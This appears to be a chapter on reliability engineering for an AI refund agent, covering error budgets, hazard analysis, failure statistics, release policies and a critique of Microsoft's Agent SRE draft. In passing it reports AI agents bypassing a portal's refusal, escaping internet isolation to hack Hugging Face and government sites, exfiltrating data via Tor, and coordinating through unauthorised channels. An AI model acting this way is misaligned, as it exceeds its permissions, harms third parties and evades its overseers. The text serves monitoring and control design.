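The smallest change to the method is to give each failure a weight. A team that refuses to choose weights has in effect set them all to 1, which is almost certainly wrong. Explicit weights also let the team compare all its risks in one unit and assign engineers to the work that prevents the most harm.

Suppose the refund team counts a wrong refund as 1 point and keeps its monthly budget of 300:

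| Failure | Weight | Number this month | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistyped reply | 0.1 | 400 | 40 |
| Wrong refund | 1 | 150 | 150 |
| Disclosure of one customer's records | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Deleted order database | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 290 |

Weighting failures makes alerts respond to severity. If a page fires when the agent uses 2% of its budget (6 points) within an hour, a single disclosure triggers it.

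The agent disclosed a customer's records and still met its objective. Weights make some failures count for more than others, but a team can still offset a serious failure by having fewer minor ones. If the team had cut wrong refunds from 250 to 150 the month before, it would have made room in the budget for the disclosure. The team could raise the weight above 300 so that one disclosure always exceeds the budget, but then it would no longer be trading disclosures against other failures and wouldn't need a weight for them.

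A second problem is that the monthly score rarely reflects the risk of very rare failures. Suppose the agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deleting the database in any month. The expected loss is 10 points a month, but 999 months in 1,000 show zero. If someone gives the agent broader access and the risk rises to 1 in 100, the expected loss becomes 100 points, a third of the budget, yet the dashboard would most likely keep showing zero for years. Weights are therefore more useful when combined with estimated probabilities to decide how much to spend on prevention than for scoring the past month.

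### Separate budgets by severity

If each class of failure has its own budget, a drop in mistyped replies can't offset a disclosure. Each class can also have its own alerts and responsible person. Separate budgets extend the earlier separation of objectives by behaviour, and they work well as long as failures in each class are common enough to measure.

The table below shows how quickly that stops being true. The last column gives the chance that the refund agent stays within a monthly budget when its true failure rate is twice the tolerated rate, assuming independent failures.

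| Class | Tolerated rate | Failures allowed in 6,000 tasks | Chance of missing a doubled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refund | 5% | 300 | Almost 0% |
| Refund to a stranger's card | 0.1% | 6 | 5% |
| Disclosure of private records | 0.01% | 0.6 | 30% |
| Deleted database | 0.0001% | 0.006 | 99% |

A budget of 0.6 disclosures is also hard to interpret. An agent that runs exactly at the tolerated rate has at least one disclosure in 45% of months, and each of those months exceeds the budget. The team can't tell whether the agent has gotten worse or the month was unlucky, so it has to investigate every disclosure anyway. When a budget permits fewer than a handful of failures a month, it is little more than a rule for responding to each one.

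### No budget for some classes

A team can make that rule explicit by refusing to budget for certain failures. It restricts what the agent may do to try to make them impossible, and pages someone whenever one happens. Under Falzone and Treynor Sloss's budget of zero, a team must likewise prevent failures, not just make them rare and repair them quickly. A nonzero budget also permits some failures, so if the team may have six disclosures a month, an engineer who has seen only two has no obvious reason to fix the fault behind them.

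Restricting an agent's permissions puts an action out of its reach, whereas a runtime check can misjudge the action. The refund agent's credentials could allow it to open only the orders of the customer it has identified, send refunds only to the original payment method, and delete nothing. These limits would still hold if a customer misled the model.

Restricting an agent's permissions makes it somewhat less useful. An agent that can't open other people's orders can't help someone return a present that a friend bought. AISI had allowed internet access because the agents needed to download tools. It now requires staff to justify such access instead of granting it by default.

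Permissions also fail when an agent can get around the software that enforces them. The Medicare portal refused the agent, but the agent found a way around the refusal. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a more serious case from July 2026, in which models under test got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring raised no alert, and OpenAI learned of the breach about a week later.

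A ban therefore also needs a page on every event. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports Kwon's testimony that an alarm now goes off whenever a model in training uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. Kwon said this allowed OpenAI to warn the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. That is much faster than twelve weeks, but it is one case from the company's own account. AISI's experience also supports alerts on single events. Its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and stopped all the runs within an hour. The unsanctioned behaviour had gone undetected for three days because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

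Paging on every event is practical only if the detector rarely raises false alarms. Suppose the refund agent discloses private records once in 100,000 tasks, or about every 500 days. A model judge with a specificity of 99% would send 60 false pages a month, and operators would probably stop reading them before the first real disclosure. To keep false pages to one a month, the detector can wrongly flag at most one task in 6,000. A rule that checks whether the customer number on each record in a reply matches the identified customer's should make far fewer mistakes than the judge. The team should also test the detector periodically with a staged disclosure, because an absence of pages could mean either that the agent is safe or that the detector is broken.

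### Hazard analysis in place of counting

Counting can't reveal a failure that has never happened. Falzone and Treynor Sloss describe how Google looks for such failures with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method based on the work of Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT. STPA treats an accident as a loss of control over a system rather than a chain of broken parts. Engineers list the actions that control the system and ask how each could be unsafe. There are only four ways, shown here for the refund agent:

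| How an action can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| It doesn't happen when it should | The agent doesn't ask an employee to approve an $8,000 refund |
| It is wrong or inadequate | The agent pays another customer's card |
| It happens at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The agent pays before it has identified the customer |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The agent keeps access to a customer's records after the conversation ends |

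The engineers then ask what could lead to each unsafe action. The controller may behave wrongly or receive wrong information, its command may never arrive, or the system that receives it may misbehave. Falzone and Treynor Sloss say that engineers often understand the information a controller receives less well than the commands it sends. For example, the refund agent's lookup might return the record of a different customer with the same name. The agent would then read that customer's address to the user, even though it had followed its instructions correctly.

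In 2021, an automated quota cut caused a significant outage at Google. A program reduced the computing quota of services that consistently used less than they had. It received a figure that was too low for a critical service and calculated a quota far below what the service needed. The program waited several weeks before making the cut so that someone could intervene, but it sent no notice of the pending change.

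In STPA, those weeks are a hazard state, a condition that leads to a loss when circumstances are bad enough. A hazard state can last much longer than an accident, so a team has more time to notice it. For example, a program could try every hour to open a stranger's order with the refund agent's credentials, and page someone if it succeeds. The team would learn of the faulty permission before a customer's data reached anyone. AISI's test was arguably in a hazard state before the first unsanctioned action, because the agents had open internet access and nobody was watching them live. AISI had accepted that risk with earlier models and says it didn't reconsider the risk quickly enough as capabilities advanced.

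Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that each analysis took only weeks of engineering time and that the analyses together uncovered hundreds of scenarios. They advocate the method and give no comparison with teams that didn't use it, so it's unclear how many of those scenarios would have caused an outage. Google has continued the work and now offers talks on STPA and on a companion method for analysing past incidents.

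A language model makes hazard analysis harder because engineers can't list all the ways it might misbehave. They can instead assume that the model may attempt anything its permissions allow, and examine the controls around it. AISI similarly concluded that containment shouldn't depend on the model choosing to respect its boundaries. But hazard analysis doesn't measure whether 4% or 8% of refunds are wrong, so the refund team still needs to count ordinary failures.

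The team can combine these approaches for the refund agent. Mistyped replies and wrong refunds can each have a budget. Disclosures get no budget, and the team uses hazard analysis to find the permissions and pages it needs. How the team treats a deleted database depends on the backups. If the shop regularly practises restoring them and loses at most ten minutes of orders, deletion becomes an outage with limited losses, and making a failure reversible in this way may be easier than making it impossible.

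### What zero tolerance can mean

A team can make promises about its own conduct. It can promise that it won't accept a disclosure of private data in exchange for any other benefit, that it won't knowingly give the agent a way to cause one, and that every disclosure will page someone and lead to a repair. It can't guarantee that disclosures will never happen, because an agent with access to any private data can disclose it. Removing the last of that risk would mean switching the agent off, and the employees who took over its work would sometimes disclose data too.

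Nor can a clean record show that the risk is zero. If each run fails independently with probability *p*, the chance that *n* runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is called the rule of three because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If all 122 of AISI's runs had been clean, the true rate of unsanctioned behaviour could still have been as high as 2.5%. After a clean month of 6,000 tasks, the refund agent's disclosure rate could be as high as 1 in 2,000. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean tasks, or five months of work. If one of those tasks contains a disclosure, the requirement rises to about 47,000 tasks.

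A rate of 1 in 10,000 would still mean seven disclosures a year. If the shop wants no more than one in ten years, the limit is 1 in 720,000 tasks, and showing that it meets this limit takes 2.16 million runs without a disclosure, or 30 years. A team that tolerates one event in a given period needs three times that period without an event to show that it meets the limit. For severe failures, the evidence therefore has to come mostly from the system's design.

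Three conditions make even these numbers optimistic:

- **The detector has to find every failure.** If it finds only a share *s*, the limit becomes 3 ÷ (n × s). With the 80% sensitivity assumed earlier for the refund team's judge, 30,000 runs become 37,500. With the 8% that Im measured for GPT-4.1 mini, they become 375,000, or more than five years.
- **The agent has to stay the same.** If the provider replaces the model every three months, each version handles only 18,000 tasks, and a clean record can't show a rate below 1 in 6,000.
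- **The runs have to resemble future work.** Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breach of Australian government websites like OpenAI's. For 300 million transcripts, the rule would give a limit of 1 in 100 million. But in Anthropic's hacking tests, Claude broke into a real organisation about once in 47,000 runs. The two searches covered different events, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a clean record in everyday conversations clearly says little about an agent that someone has asked to hack.

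A team can collect clean runs faster by using synthetic tasks in a test copy of the shop, where 30,000 runs might take a day. But a clever attacker will look for situations the team left out.

### Failures that arrive together

Every budget so far, including the one for ordinary mistakes, relies on an average over time, which doesn't show that agents sharing a model can all fail at once. Suppose the shop runs ten agents like the refund agent, and each has a 1% chance in any month of a fault that makes all its refunds wrong. On average, 0.1 agents a month have the fault, whether or not the faults are related. But the chance that all ten fail in the same month is practically zero if the faults are independent, and 1% if they all come from the shared model. The shop's employees might manage to take over one agent's 200 tasks a day, but not 2,000 from all ten.

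Failures can cluster. In AISI's results, one model accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, and most of those came from a single sustained effort. Agents can also make each other's failures worse. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate and instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and used. OpenAI likewise attributes the Hugging Face breach mainly to one internal model and says its models communicated through unauthorised channels.

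Clustering weakens the rule of three as well. If runs come in groups of 100 that succeed or fail together, 30,000 clean runs amount to only 300 independent tests. They show that fewer than 1% of groups fail, a much weaker bound than the 1 in 10,000 that 30,000 independent runs would give.

The best response is to limit the total damage the agents can do together. The refund tool could stop paying once the ten agents' combined refunds in an hour reach twice the usual amount, then wait for an employee. The shop could also give a new model to one agent first, and prevent agents from writing to storage that other agents read. Running some agents on another company's model would help only partly, since models from both Anthropic and OpenAI took unsanctioned actions in AISI's test.

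### A budget met at one group's expense

An agent can also meet its objective because most customers get good service and a few get very bad service. Suppose 600 of the refund agent's 6,000 tasks come from customers who write in Spanish, and 150 of those fail. Another 150 fail among the remaining 5,400:

| Customers | Tasks | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing in Spanish | 600 | 150 | 25% |
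| All others | 5,400 | 150 | 2.8% |
| Total | 6,000 | 300 | 5% |

The agent has exactly met its target, even though a quarter of Spanish-language tasks have gone wrong. Severity weights don't help, because every wrong refund costs about the same. The failures are interchangeable for the shop, but good service to one customer doesn't compensate another.

The team can set a limit for each group, such as no more than 10% wrong outcomes for customers writing in any one language. A random sample of 600 reviews includes only about 60 Spanish conversations, which would put their failure rate between 14% and 36%. That range is wide, but all of it is above the limit. Detecting a smaller gap would require extra reviews for that group. The team should choose the groups in advance, because testing 20 groups with a 5% chance of a false alarm each gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

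A group may also have a higher failure rate because its requests are harder. But if employees get 96% of the same Spanish requests right, difficulty isn't the cause, and the shop could send those requests to employees until the agent improves.

Limits by group still leave out people who never used the agent. The open-source maintainer in AISI's test and the Australian agency in OpenAI's case had no tasks in those organisations' counts. OpenAI now deals with such harm case by case. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* reports that the company sorts incidents by type, such as bypassing access controls or using exposed passwords, and notifies the affected organisations. For the refund agent, the person left out might be a stranger whose card number a customer typed by mistake, and who can't complain because they don't know the shop exists.

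## Error budget policies and who may change the strictness

The refund team needs an error budget policy, a written agreement on what people do as failures use up the budget and who decides. A budget of 300 failures doesn't by itself stop anyone from releasing a new prompt after failure 301. According to the monitoring vendor OpenObserve, teams without a policy either ignore the budget or stop everything when it runs out, including the repair that would have ended the incident. The team can also use the policy to settle who may loosen or tighten a runtime check.

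### What Google puts in a policy

Google's *Example Error Budget Policy*, an appendix to the 2018 workbook, requires a team to write a postmortem (an account of what went wrong and why) if one incident uses more than 20% of the error budget over four weeks. The postmortem must include at least one top-priority action to address the root cause. If one class of outage uses more than 20% over a quarter, the team must make fixing it a top priority in its next quarterly plan. The chief technology officer settles disputes about the budget calculation or the required response.

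Once a service has used up its error budget, Google suggests that developers put recent reliability bugs first, work only on reliability problems until the service meets its objective, or freeze certain changes. *Determining error budgets and policies*, from the vendor Blameless, quotes Google's explanation that the policy isn't a punishment and that it gives teams permission to concentrate on reliability when the data show that it's needed. Blameless also describes a harsher step, in which operations staff can hand on-call duty back to the developers if a service can't stay within budget over an agreed period.

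A freeze also needs a rule for ending it. Google Cloud (2018) recommends waiting until 20% of the budget is available again, so that a small setback doesn't restart the freeze. With a rolling period, an outage that uses up the month's budget in one day would freeze releases for a month, even if the team repaired the fault within the hour. Google Cloud concedes that a month-long freeze may be unacceptable, but asks teams to at least slow releases drastically.

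Google also says an error budget policy should list its authors, reviewers and approvers, and the date of its next review. The service-level objective needs an owner with the authority to make tradeoffs between new features and reliability. The document that defines the objective should give the reasons for each number and say if it was a guess, because a later engineer might otherwise mistake the guess for evidence.

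The product manager, the developers and the reliability engineers all have to approve the error budget policy, and Google uses their approval to test the objective. If the developers won't stop feature work at 95%, for example, either the objective is too strict or they haven't accepted what meeting it requires.

### A policy for the refund agent

A freeze on releases works best when a team's own changes cause most of its failures. The refund agent can also get worse because the provider updates the model, or because customers start asking about a new kind of product. The team can pin the model's version where the provider allows it, but it can't freeze its customers. Its policy therefore has to cover the runtime check as well as releases:

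| Clause | Content |
|---|---|
| Objectives | Over the last 30 days, at least 95% of tasks end correctly, and the check wrongly stops at most 5% |
| Measurement | People review a sample of all tasks, including stopped ones |
| Owner | The product manager for refunds; the support manager and the lead engineer also approve the policy |
| Changes covered | The model, the agent's instructions, its tools and their permissions, the runtime check, and the judge |
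| Exceptions | Repairs for the current problem, security fixes, changes that the law or the shop's returns policy requires, a forced change of model, and narrower permissions |
| Disputes | The chief operating officer decides within two working days |
| Next review | Monthly for the first half-year, then quarterly, and after every change of model |

The response depends on the estimated number of failures in the last 30 days:

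| Failures | Model, prompt and tool changes | Runtime check |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 240 | Normal releases, each on 10% of tasks first | May become one step looser, with two approvals |
| 241 to 300 | One change at a time, and no new tools | No loosening |
| More than 300 | Exceptions only, until the estimate is back to 240 | Employees also approve every refund over $50 |

Stopping at 240 wrong outcomes leaves the 20% buffer that Google Cloud recommends. It also allows for measurement error, since an estimate of 240 from 600 well-chosen reviews has an interval of about 180 to 300. If each change is tried on 10% of tasks first, a disastrous prompt harms 20 customers a day instead of 200. Any incident that causes more than 60 wrong outcomes (20% of the budget) also gets a postmortem, following Google's example.

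Exceptions to a release freeze matter more for an agent than for a website. If the shop shortens its returns period from 30 days to 14, the agent's instructions have to change that day, because the old text would produce wrong refunds. A provider may also retire the model during a freeze, which forces a move to another one. The owner should approve each exception by name, so that reviewers can check at the next review whether a large share of releases were classed as repairs.

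Google prefers a rolling period to a calendar month, since customers don't forget an outage when a new month begins. It also recommends a whole number of weeks. A 30-day period can contain four weekends or five, and that difference alone could change the refund agent's figures, so a real team should probably use 28 days.

### Microsoft's draft specification

A team could also adopt a ready-made set of rules. Microsoft's *Agent SRE Governance* (2025) is a draft specification for software that applies error budgets to agents. It covers eight indicators with default targets, of which these four bear most directly on refunds:

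| Indicator | Default target | Measured over | What it allows the refund agent in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 99.5% | 30 days | 30 failures in 6,000 tasks |
| Choice of the correct tool | 99.9% | 7 days | 30 wrong choices in 30,000 calls |
| Hallucination, as judged by a model | At most 5% | 24 hours | 300 tasks with an invented claim |
| Compliance with policies | 100% | 24 hours | No violations |

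The other four cover response time, cost per task, how many times agents may pass a task along, and how far an agent's stated confidence differs from its success rate.

Microsoft gives no reasons for these numbers, and they don't fit together well. The 30 permitted wrong tool choices alone could use up all 30 permitted task failures. The hallucination target permits ten times as many invented claims as failed tasks, which makes sense only if nine in ten of those claims do no harm. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of sound replies, as the refund team's judge does, an agent that never invented anything would already reach the hallucination limit.

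#### Four mistakes in the arithmetic

The specification calculates the burn rate as follows:

allowed error rate = error budget ÷ objective's period in seconds

burn rate = observed error rate ÷ allowed error rate

The division by seconds is wrong because it turns the allowed rate into a share per second, while the observed rate is a plain share, such as 5%, so the two have different units. In Microsoft's example, 5 of 100 events fail against a target of 99.5%. The specification gives a burn rate of 25,906,735 and describes the budget as "consumed almost instantly". By the usual definition, which Honeycomb's documentation also gives, the correct figure is 0.05 ÷ 0.005 = 10.

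The mistake makes the alerts useless. Microsoft sets a warning at a burn rate of 2 and a critical alert at 10, both over 24 hours. If the refund agent fails one of a day's 200 tasks, its true burn rate is 0.1, but the formula gives 259,200. Both alerts would fire at the first failure, even though an agent that is exactly on target fails ten tasks a day.

With the correct formula and a 95% target, the warning would fire at 20 failures among a day's 200 tasks. If the team checked once a day, chance alone would cause that about once a year. The critical alert would need 100 failures. Even if every refund started going wrong, the critical alert would take more than 11 hours to fire, compared with 36 minutes for the fastest of the recalculated pages.

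Microsoft also tracks the budget incorrectly. It stores the budget as a share of events (0.005 for a 99.5% target) but adds 1 to the amount used for each failure, so the first failure always exhausts the budget. The mistake is not apparent in the specification's example, because one failure in ten events is a 10% failure rate, well above the 0.5% allowed. One failure in 6,000 events would also exhaust the budget, although the agent should have 29 of its 30 allowed failures left.

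Third, the amount used never goes down. The budget has a period of 30 days, but the software keeps counting failures from old events, even though it may discard the events themselves. Suppose someone corrected the second mistake and gave the refund agent a budget of 300 failures. At a failure rate of 4%, the agent would meet its objective every month but use up the budget after 37 days and never get it back.

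The last mistake appears when a team sets targets but no budget. The software then derives a budget from what Microsoft calls the "strictest (lowest-target) indicator". That description is contradictory, because the strictest success rate is the highest. If the software picks the highest target, it uses the 100% target for policy compliance and derives a budget of zero. Under the specification, a zero budget counts as exhausted from the start, and the software checks for exhaustion before it checks for data, so an agent that has never handled a task would show as having exhausted its budget. If the software picks the lowest target instead, it might use the 5% hallucination limit and derive a budget of 95%.

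A 100% target for policy compliance can make sense as a rule for responding to every violation, such as each disclosure of private records, but it can't provide an error budget for the agent's other actions.

The specification is a draft, and Microsoft's *Agent SRE* package is a public preview whose interfaces may change, so the installed code may calculate differently from the specification. A team can check with two quick tests. At a 99.5% target, five failures in 100 events should give a burn rate of 10, and one failure in 6,000 tasks should leave 29 of the 30 allowed failures. However, software that passed these tests would not conform to the specification, which requires its own formulas.

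#### Four responses to an exhausted budget

Microsoft offers four responses when the budget runs out, and each would do something different for the refund agent:

- An alert, the default, tells someone and changes nothing else.
- A freeze halts new deployments. The current version keeps making mistakes, and the specification doesn't exempt the repair.
- Throttling makes the agent take fewer tasks. If 10% of refunds go wrong, halving the number of tasks also halves the wrong refunds, from 20 a day to 10. But it halves the budget too, so the agent remains just as far above its permitted failure rate.
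- A circuit breaker isolates the agent, and employees have to handle all 200 tasks a day.

The choice matters less than it seems, because another part of the specification classifies an exhausted budget as a highest-severity incident, which calls for an immediate page and a circuit break. A team that accepted every default would have to work out whether exhausting the budget sends a message or shuts down the agent.

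The circuit breaker can also trip while error budget remains. Microsoft describes the trigger as five failures in a row, but the detailed rule uses a count that goes up by one for each failure and down by one for each success, and the breaker trips when the count reaches five. If the refund agent's failure rate jumped to 30%, this would take about 290 tasks on average, or a day and a half. The agent would issue about 86 wrong refunds in that time.

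The record that defines an objective has fields for its name, indicators, budget, description, labels, alerts and the identifier of the "owning agent". It has no fields for the objective's human owner, its approver or its next review date. A team can add these in the free-form labels, but only if it thinks to. Microsoft also requires that the budget drive decisions about deployment and throttling, so software would act on a target that nobody is required to approve.

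### Letting autonomy follow the budget

Telukunta and colleagues go further in their CASE paper of August 2026. They propose that an agent's autonomy rise and fall with its remaining budget:

autonomy = g(remaining budget), where g never decreases as the budget grows

While enough of the error budget remains, the agent may do more on its own. As failures use up the budget, more actions go to people for review, and all expansion stops when it runs out. Invented actions, breaches of scope or policy, and cost overruns count against the budget, as do ordinary failures. Telukunta and colleagues contrast this approach with granting autonomy by an approval memo.

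This rule is attractive because it would make a team wait for a measured result before giving its agent more freedom, even if the team already feels confident. It would also take that freedom away promptly, without a meeting.

The formula leaves most of the design open, though. Even a rule that never changes the agent's autonomy satisfies it. For the refund agent, a team might fill it in like this:

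| Budget left | Refunds the agent may pay alone | Refunds that employees approve each day |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | Up to $500 | 4 |
| 20% to 50% | Up to $50 | 40 |
| Less than 20% | None | 200 |

An agent that fails exactly 4% of its tasks has 20% of its budget left, which is the boundary between the last two rows. Because its estimated failures range from about 180 to 300, it would land in the bottom row about half the time by chance. The number of daily approvals would jump between 40 and 200 even though the agent's failure rate hadn't changed. To prevent this, the team could use separate limits for tightening and loosening the checks, for example tightening when 20% of the budget is left and loosening only when it is back to 40%.

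The shop would also need employees who can take on 200 refunds a day at short notice. Telukunta and colleagues require that human oversight be able to handle the peak load, so under their standard the shop can use the bottom row only if it keeps those employees ready.

Another problem with a calendar month is that the budget starts full however badly the agent did the month before. An agent that gets 10% of refunds wrong would have full autonomy for the first week of every month. Measuring over a rolling period avoids this monthly reset.

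None of the paper's three studies tests the rule by changing an agent's autonomy according to its error budget and comparing the results. The first sorts 62 published failures of AI agents by the kind of control that failed. The second checks the documentation of 22 tools for the features the framework calls for, and the third scores 35 companies' agents using their public descriptions. In the paper's maturity model, adjusting autonomy by live error budgets is the last step before the highest level, and all 35 agents were in the lowest band. Telukunta and colleagues say they have run every mechanism they propose on large corporate platforms, but they publish no measurements for this one.

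### When the runtime check also counts the failures

Automatic adjustment is dangerous if the check supplies the number that controls it. Suppose the refund team has no separate judge, and its dashboard counts every task that the check stops as a failure. With the agent that would fail 600 of 6,000 tasks unchecked, the thresholds examined earlier give these results:

| Threshold | Stopped tasks, shown as failures | Wrong refunds that customers receive |
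|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1,350 | 60 |
| 0.7 | 576 | 240 |
| 0.8 | 396 | 312 |
| 0.9 | 223 | 420 |
| Check switched off | 0 | 600 |

The two columns move in opposite directions. At 0.9, the dashboard shows 77 failures left in the budget, but the agent is actually 120 failures over budget. A program that loosens the check whenever the budget looks healthy would loosen it again, and the dashboard would improve. This would repeat until the check was switched off and the dashboard showed no failures at all.

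Starting at 0.7, the same program would instead tighten the check until the agent paid no refunds. The dashboard shows 576 failures, so the program tightens the check. The check then stops more tasks, the dashboard shows more failures, and the program tightens the check again. Control engineers call this positive feedback, because each adjustment enlarges the error that prompted it.

The same program works if people count the refunds that were wrong instead. They find 420 at 0.9, so the program tightens to 0.8. They find 312 there, so it tightens to 0.7, where they find 240 and the program stops.

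A milder form of the problem can arise with Microsoft's policy compliance indicator, which tracks how well an agent follows the decisions of a separate policy engine. If an operator deletes a rule that the agent keeps breaking, the agent's measured compliance goes up even though its behaviour has not changed.

#### Independent measurement

For correctness, Google suggests calculating the right output by a method distinct from the system under test, and doing this for a sample because the separate method usually costs more. For the refund team, this means having people work out the right output from the returns policy and the shop's records. Using a second model as the judge is cheaper, but if it is built on the same model as the check, it may miss the same mistakes.

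The judge's average accuracy would hide this. Suppose it catches 80% of all failures but only 50% of those that got past the check. Of 240 wrong refunds that reached customers, it would find 120, and a team that assumed 80% would estimate a total of 150. The team should therefore measure the judge's sensitivity on tasks that the check let through.

Customer complaints can show when even the independent count is wrong. Google recommends comparing each day's support tickets with the budget lost that day. In its example, the two are correlated, but on one day the service lost 10% of its budget with 5 tickets, and on another it received 40 tickets and lost no budget. Google would investigate both days. If complaints about refunds double in a week when the failure count stays flat, the refund team shouldn't loosen any alerts or checks until it knows why.

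#### Slow loosening

Moving the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 raises the share of wrong refunds from 4% to 5.2%. To detect a difference that small by comparing overall failure rates, the team would need almost 4,800 random reviews before the change and as many after it. At 600 reviews a month, each set would take about eight months.

A quicker way is to review the affected refunds before changing anything. The change affects only refunds that score between 0.7 and 0.8, which is 180 a month or six a day, and the check already sends these to employees. If reviewers compared all 180 with the returns policy, they would find 72 wrong and 108 sound. Loosening the check would therefore add 72 wrong refunds and prevent 108 false stops. The monthly total of wrong refunds would rise from 240 to 312, so the owner should refuse. If a better model later produced only 20 wrong refunds in that range, and no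 more than before elsewhere, the owner could agree.

After each step, the team should keep reviewing every refund in the affected range for a month before considering another step. Customers may learn that certain claims now succeed, and the team can't see that in past data.

Tightening can be faster because its mistakes are easier to reverse. The on-call operator might tighten the check at night without approval, as long as the owner reviews the decision within a week. Without that review, each emergency would leave the check a little stricter, and it would block more customers with valid claims. Restoring the last approved version of a broken check shouldn't count as loosening. Otherwise, if a database change made the check stop every refund, 200 customers a day would have to wait for two signatures.

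#### Human approval

Any change that loosens the check needs approval from someone who bears the consequences of wrong refunds. The refund policy requires two approvals because an engineer who has to reduce handovers has a reason to prefer a loose check, while a support manager who answers the complaints has a reason to review the change carefully. People can approve carelessly here too, but they would see one request a month, with a table of both kinds of mistake attached, instead of 40 refunds a day.

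The agent must not be able to change the check's settings or the failure count. A related Microsoft rule forbids using input under an agent's control to choose the address that receives alerts. Microsoft's circuit breaker can isolate an agent automatically, but in the current preview only a person can reconnect it.

### Lowering the target after a breach

A team that has exceeded its error budget can get back within it by lowering its target or by narrowing its definition of failure. The refund team, with 440 failures, is 140 over budget. It could lower its target from 95% to 92%, which would raise the budget to 480 and leave room for 40 more failures. Or it could keep the 95% target and reclassify 150 refunds with small errors as "rounding differences", which would lower the count to 290. Customers would receive the same refunds in both cases. A team can redefine failure more easily for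 an agent than for a web server because somebody has to judge each refund, and the team can edit the document that contains the rules for judging.

Site reliability engineers sometimes relax a target after missing it. Google's workbook has a table of recommended actions based on whether the service met its objective, how much manual work it needs and how satisfied its customers are. Google recommends loosening the objective when the service misses it but customers are satisfied, and tightening it when the service meets it but customers are unhappy.

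Engineers can also excuse a breach without changing the target. In an example from Google Cloud, an outage uses 70% of a service's 30-day budget, and background errors take it over the limit. If the reliability engineers consider this kind of fault rare or well fixed enough, they declare the service "brought back into SLO" and don't escalate further. Google Cloud says it designed the policy to favour development speed. The example policy in Google's workbook also makes an exception for miscategorised errors that used up budget without affecting any user.

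These rules and worked examples show that respected practice lets teams negotiate the response to a breach, but only if they have a reason from outside the failure count, such as satisfied customers or a repaired fault. In Google Cloud's example, the reliability engineers make that judgement. The rules and examples don't show how often teams lower a target merely to end a freeze.

Customer satisfaction is a poor basis for setting a refund agent's objective, because customers who are refunded too much have no reason to complain. A team that followed Google's table could loosen the objective because customers were happy with excessive refunds.

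Objectives can also be seen as a basis for renegotiation. Honeycomb's *Goals Are SLOs for an Agentic World* (2026), which promotes a product called Goal Agents, describes objectives as always having been "meant to start a conversation" about what good service looks like. In an announcement of a simpler way to create objectives, Honeycomb says engineers and product managers should talk through the hard decisions early, so that they already agree on the context when a goal is at risk. This supports discussion before a breach, but gives little support to a team that wants to change its target afterwards.

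Phorest, a Honeycomb customer, takes a stricter line. Honeycomb quotes Paul Dailly, an engineer there, who calls objectives "a kind of contract" between product managers and engineers. If Phorest misses an objective, it halts other work and fixes the problem. Both statements come from marketing material, so they show that the two attitudes exist, but not which one produces more reliable services.

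The freeze and the extra approvals stay in force while the refund team discusses whether 95% is the right target. Any new target or definition applies from the next period, and the team recalculates the last few months with it. If the new definition reduces this month's failures from 440 to 290, it will probably lower last month's count too, so comparing the recalculated months shows whether the agent has improved or only the counting has changed. The owner should also ask whether the team would have proposed the change while it was within budget.

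Graduated responses help too, because a total freeze gives everyone a strong reason to dispute the count. Google treats such disputes as a sign that the policy needs work. If people refuse to carry out the policy after the budget runs out, it goes back to them for approval.

Sometimes a lower target better reflects what the service can do. The refund agent currently gets 92.7% of tasks right, so a 95% objective would keep the team in a permanent freeze. Google's solution is to enforce a target the service can meet and track the stricter one as an "aspirational" objective, which the policy explicitly exempts from any action. The refund team could enforce 92% and track 95%. But a 92% target allows 180 more wrong outcomes a month than the shop considered acceptable, at an average cost of $25 each, so the approvers should give it an end date.
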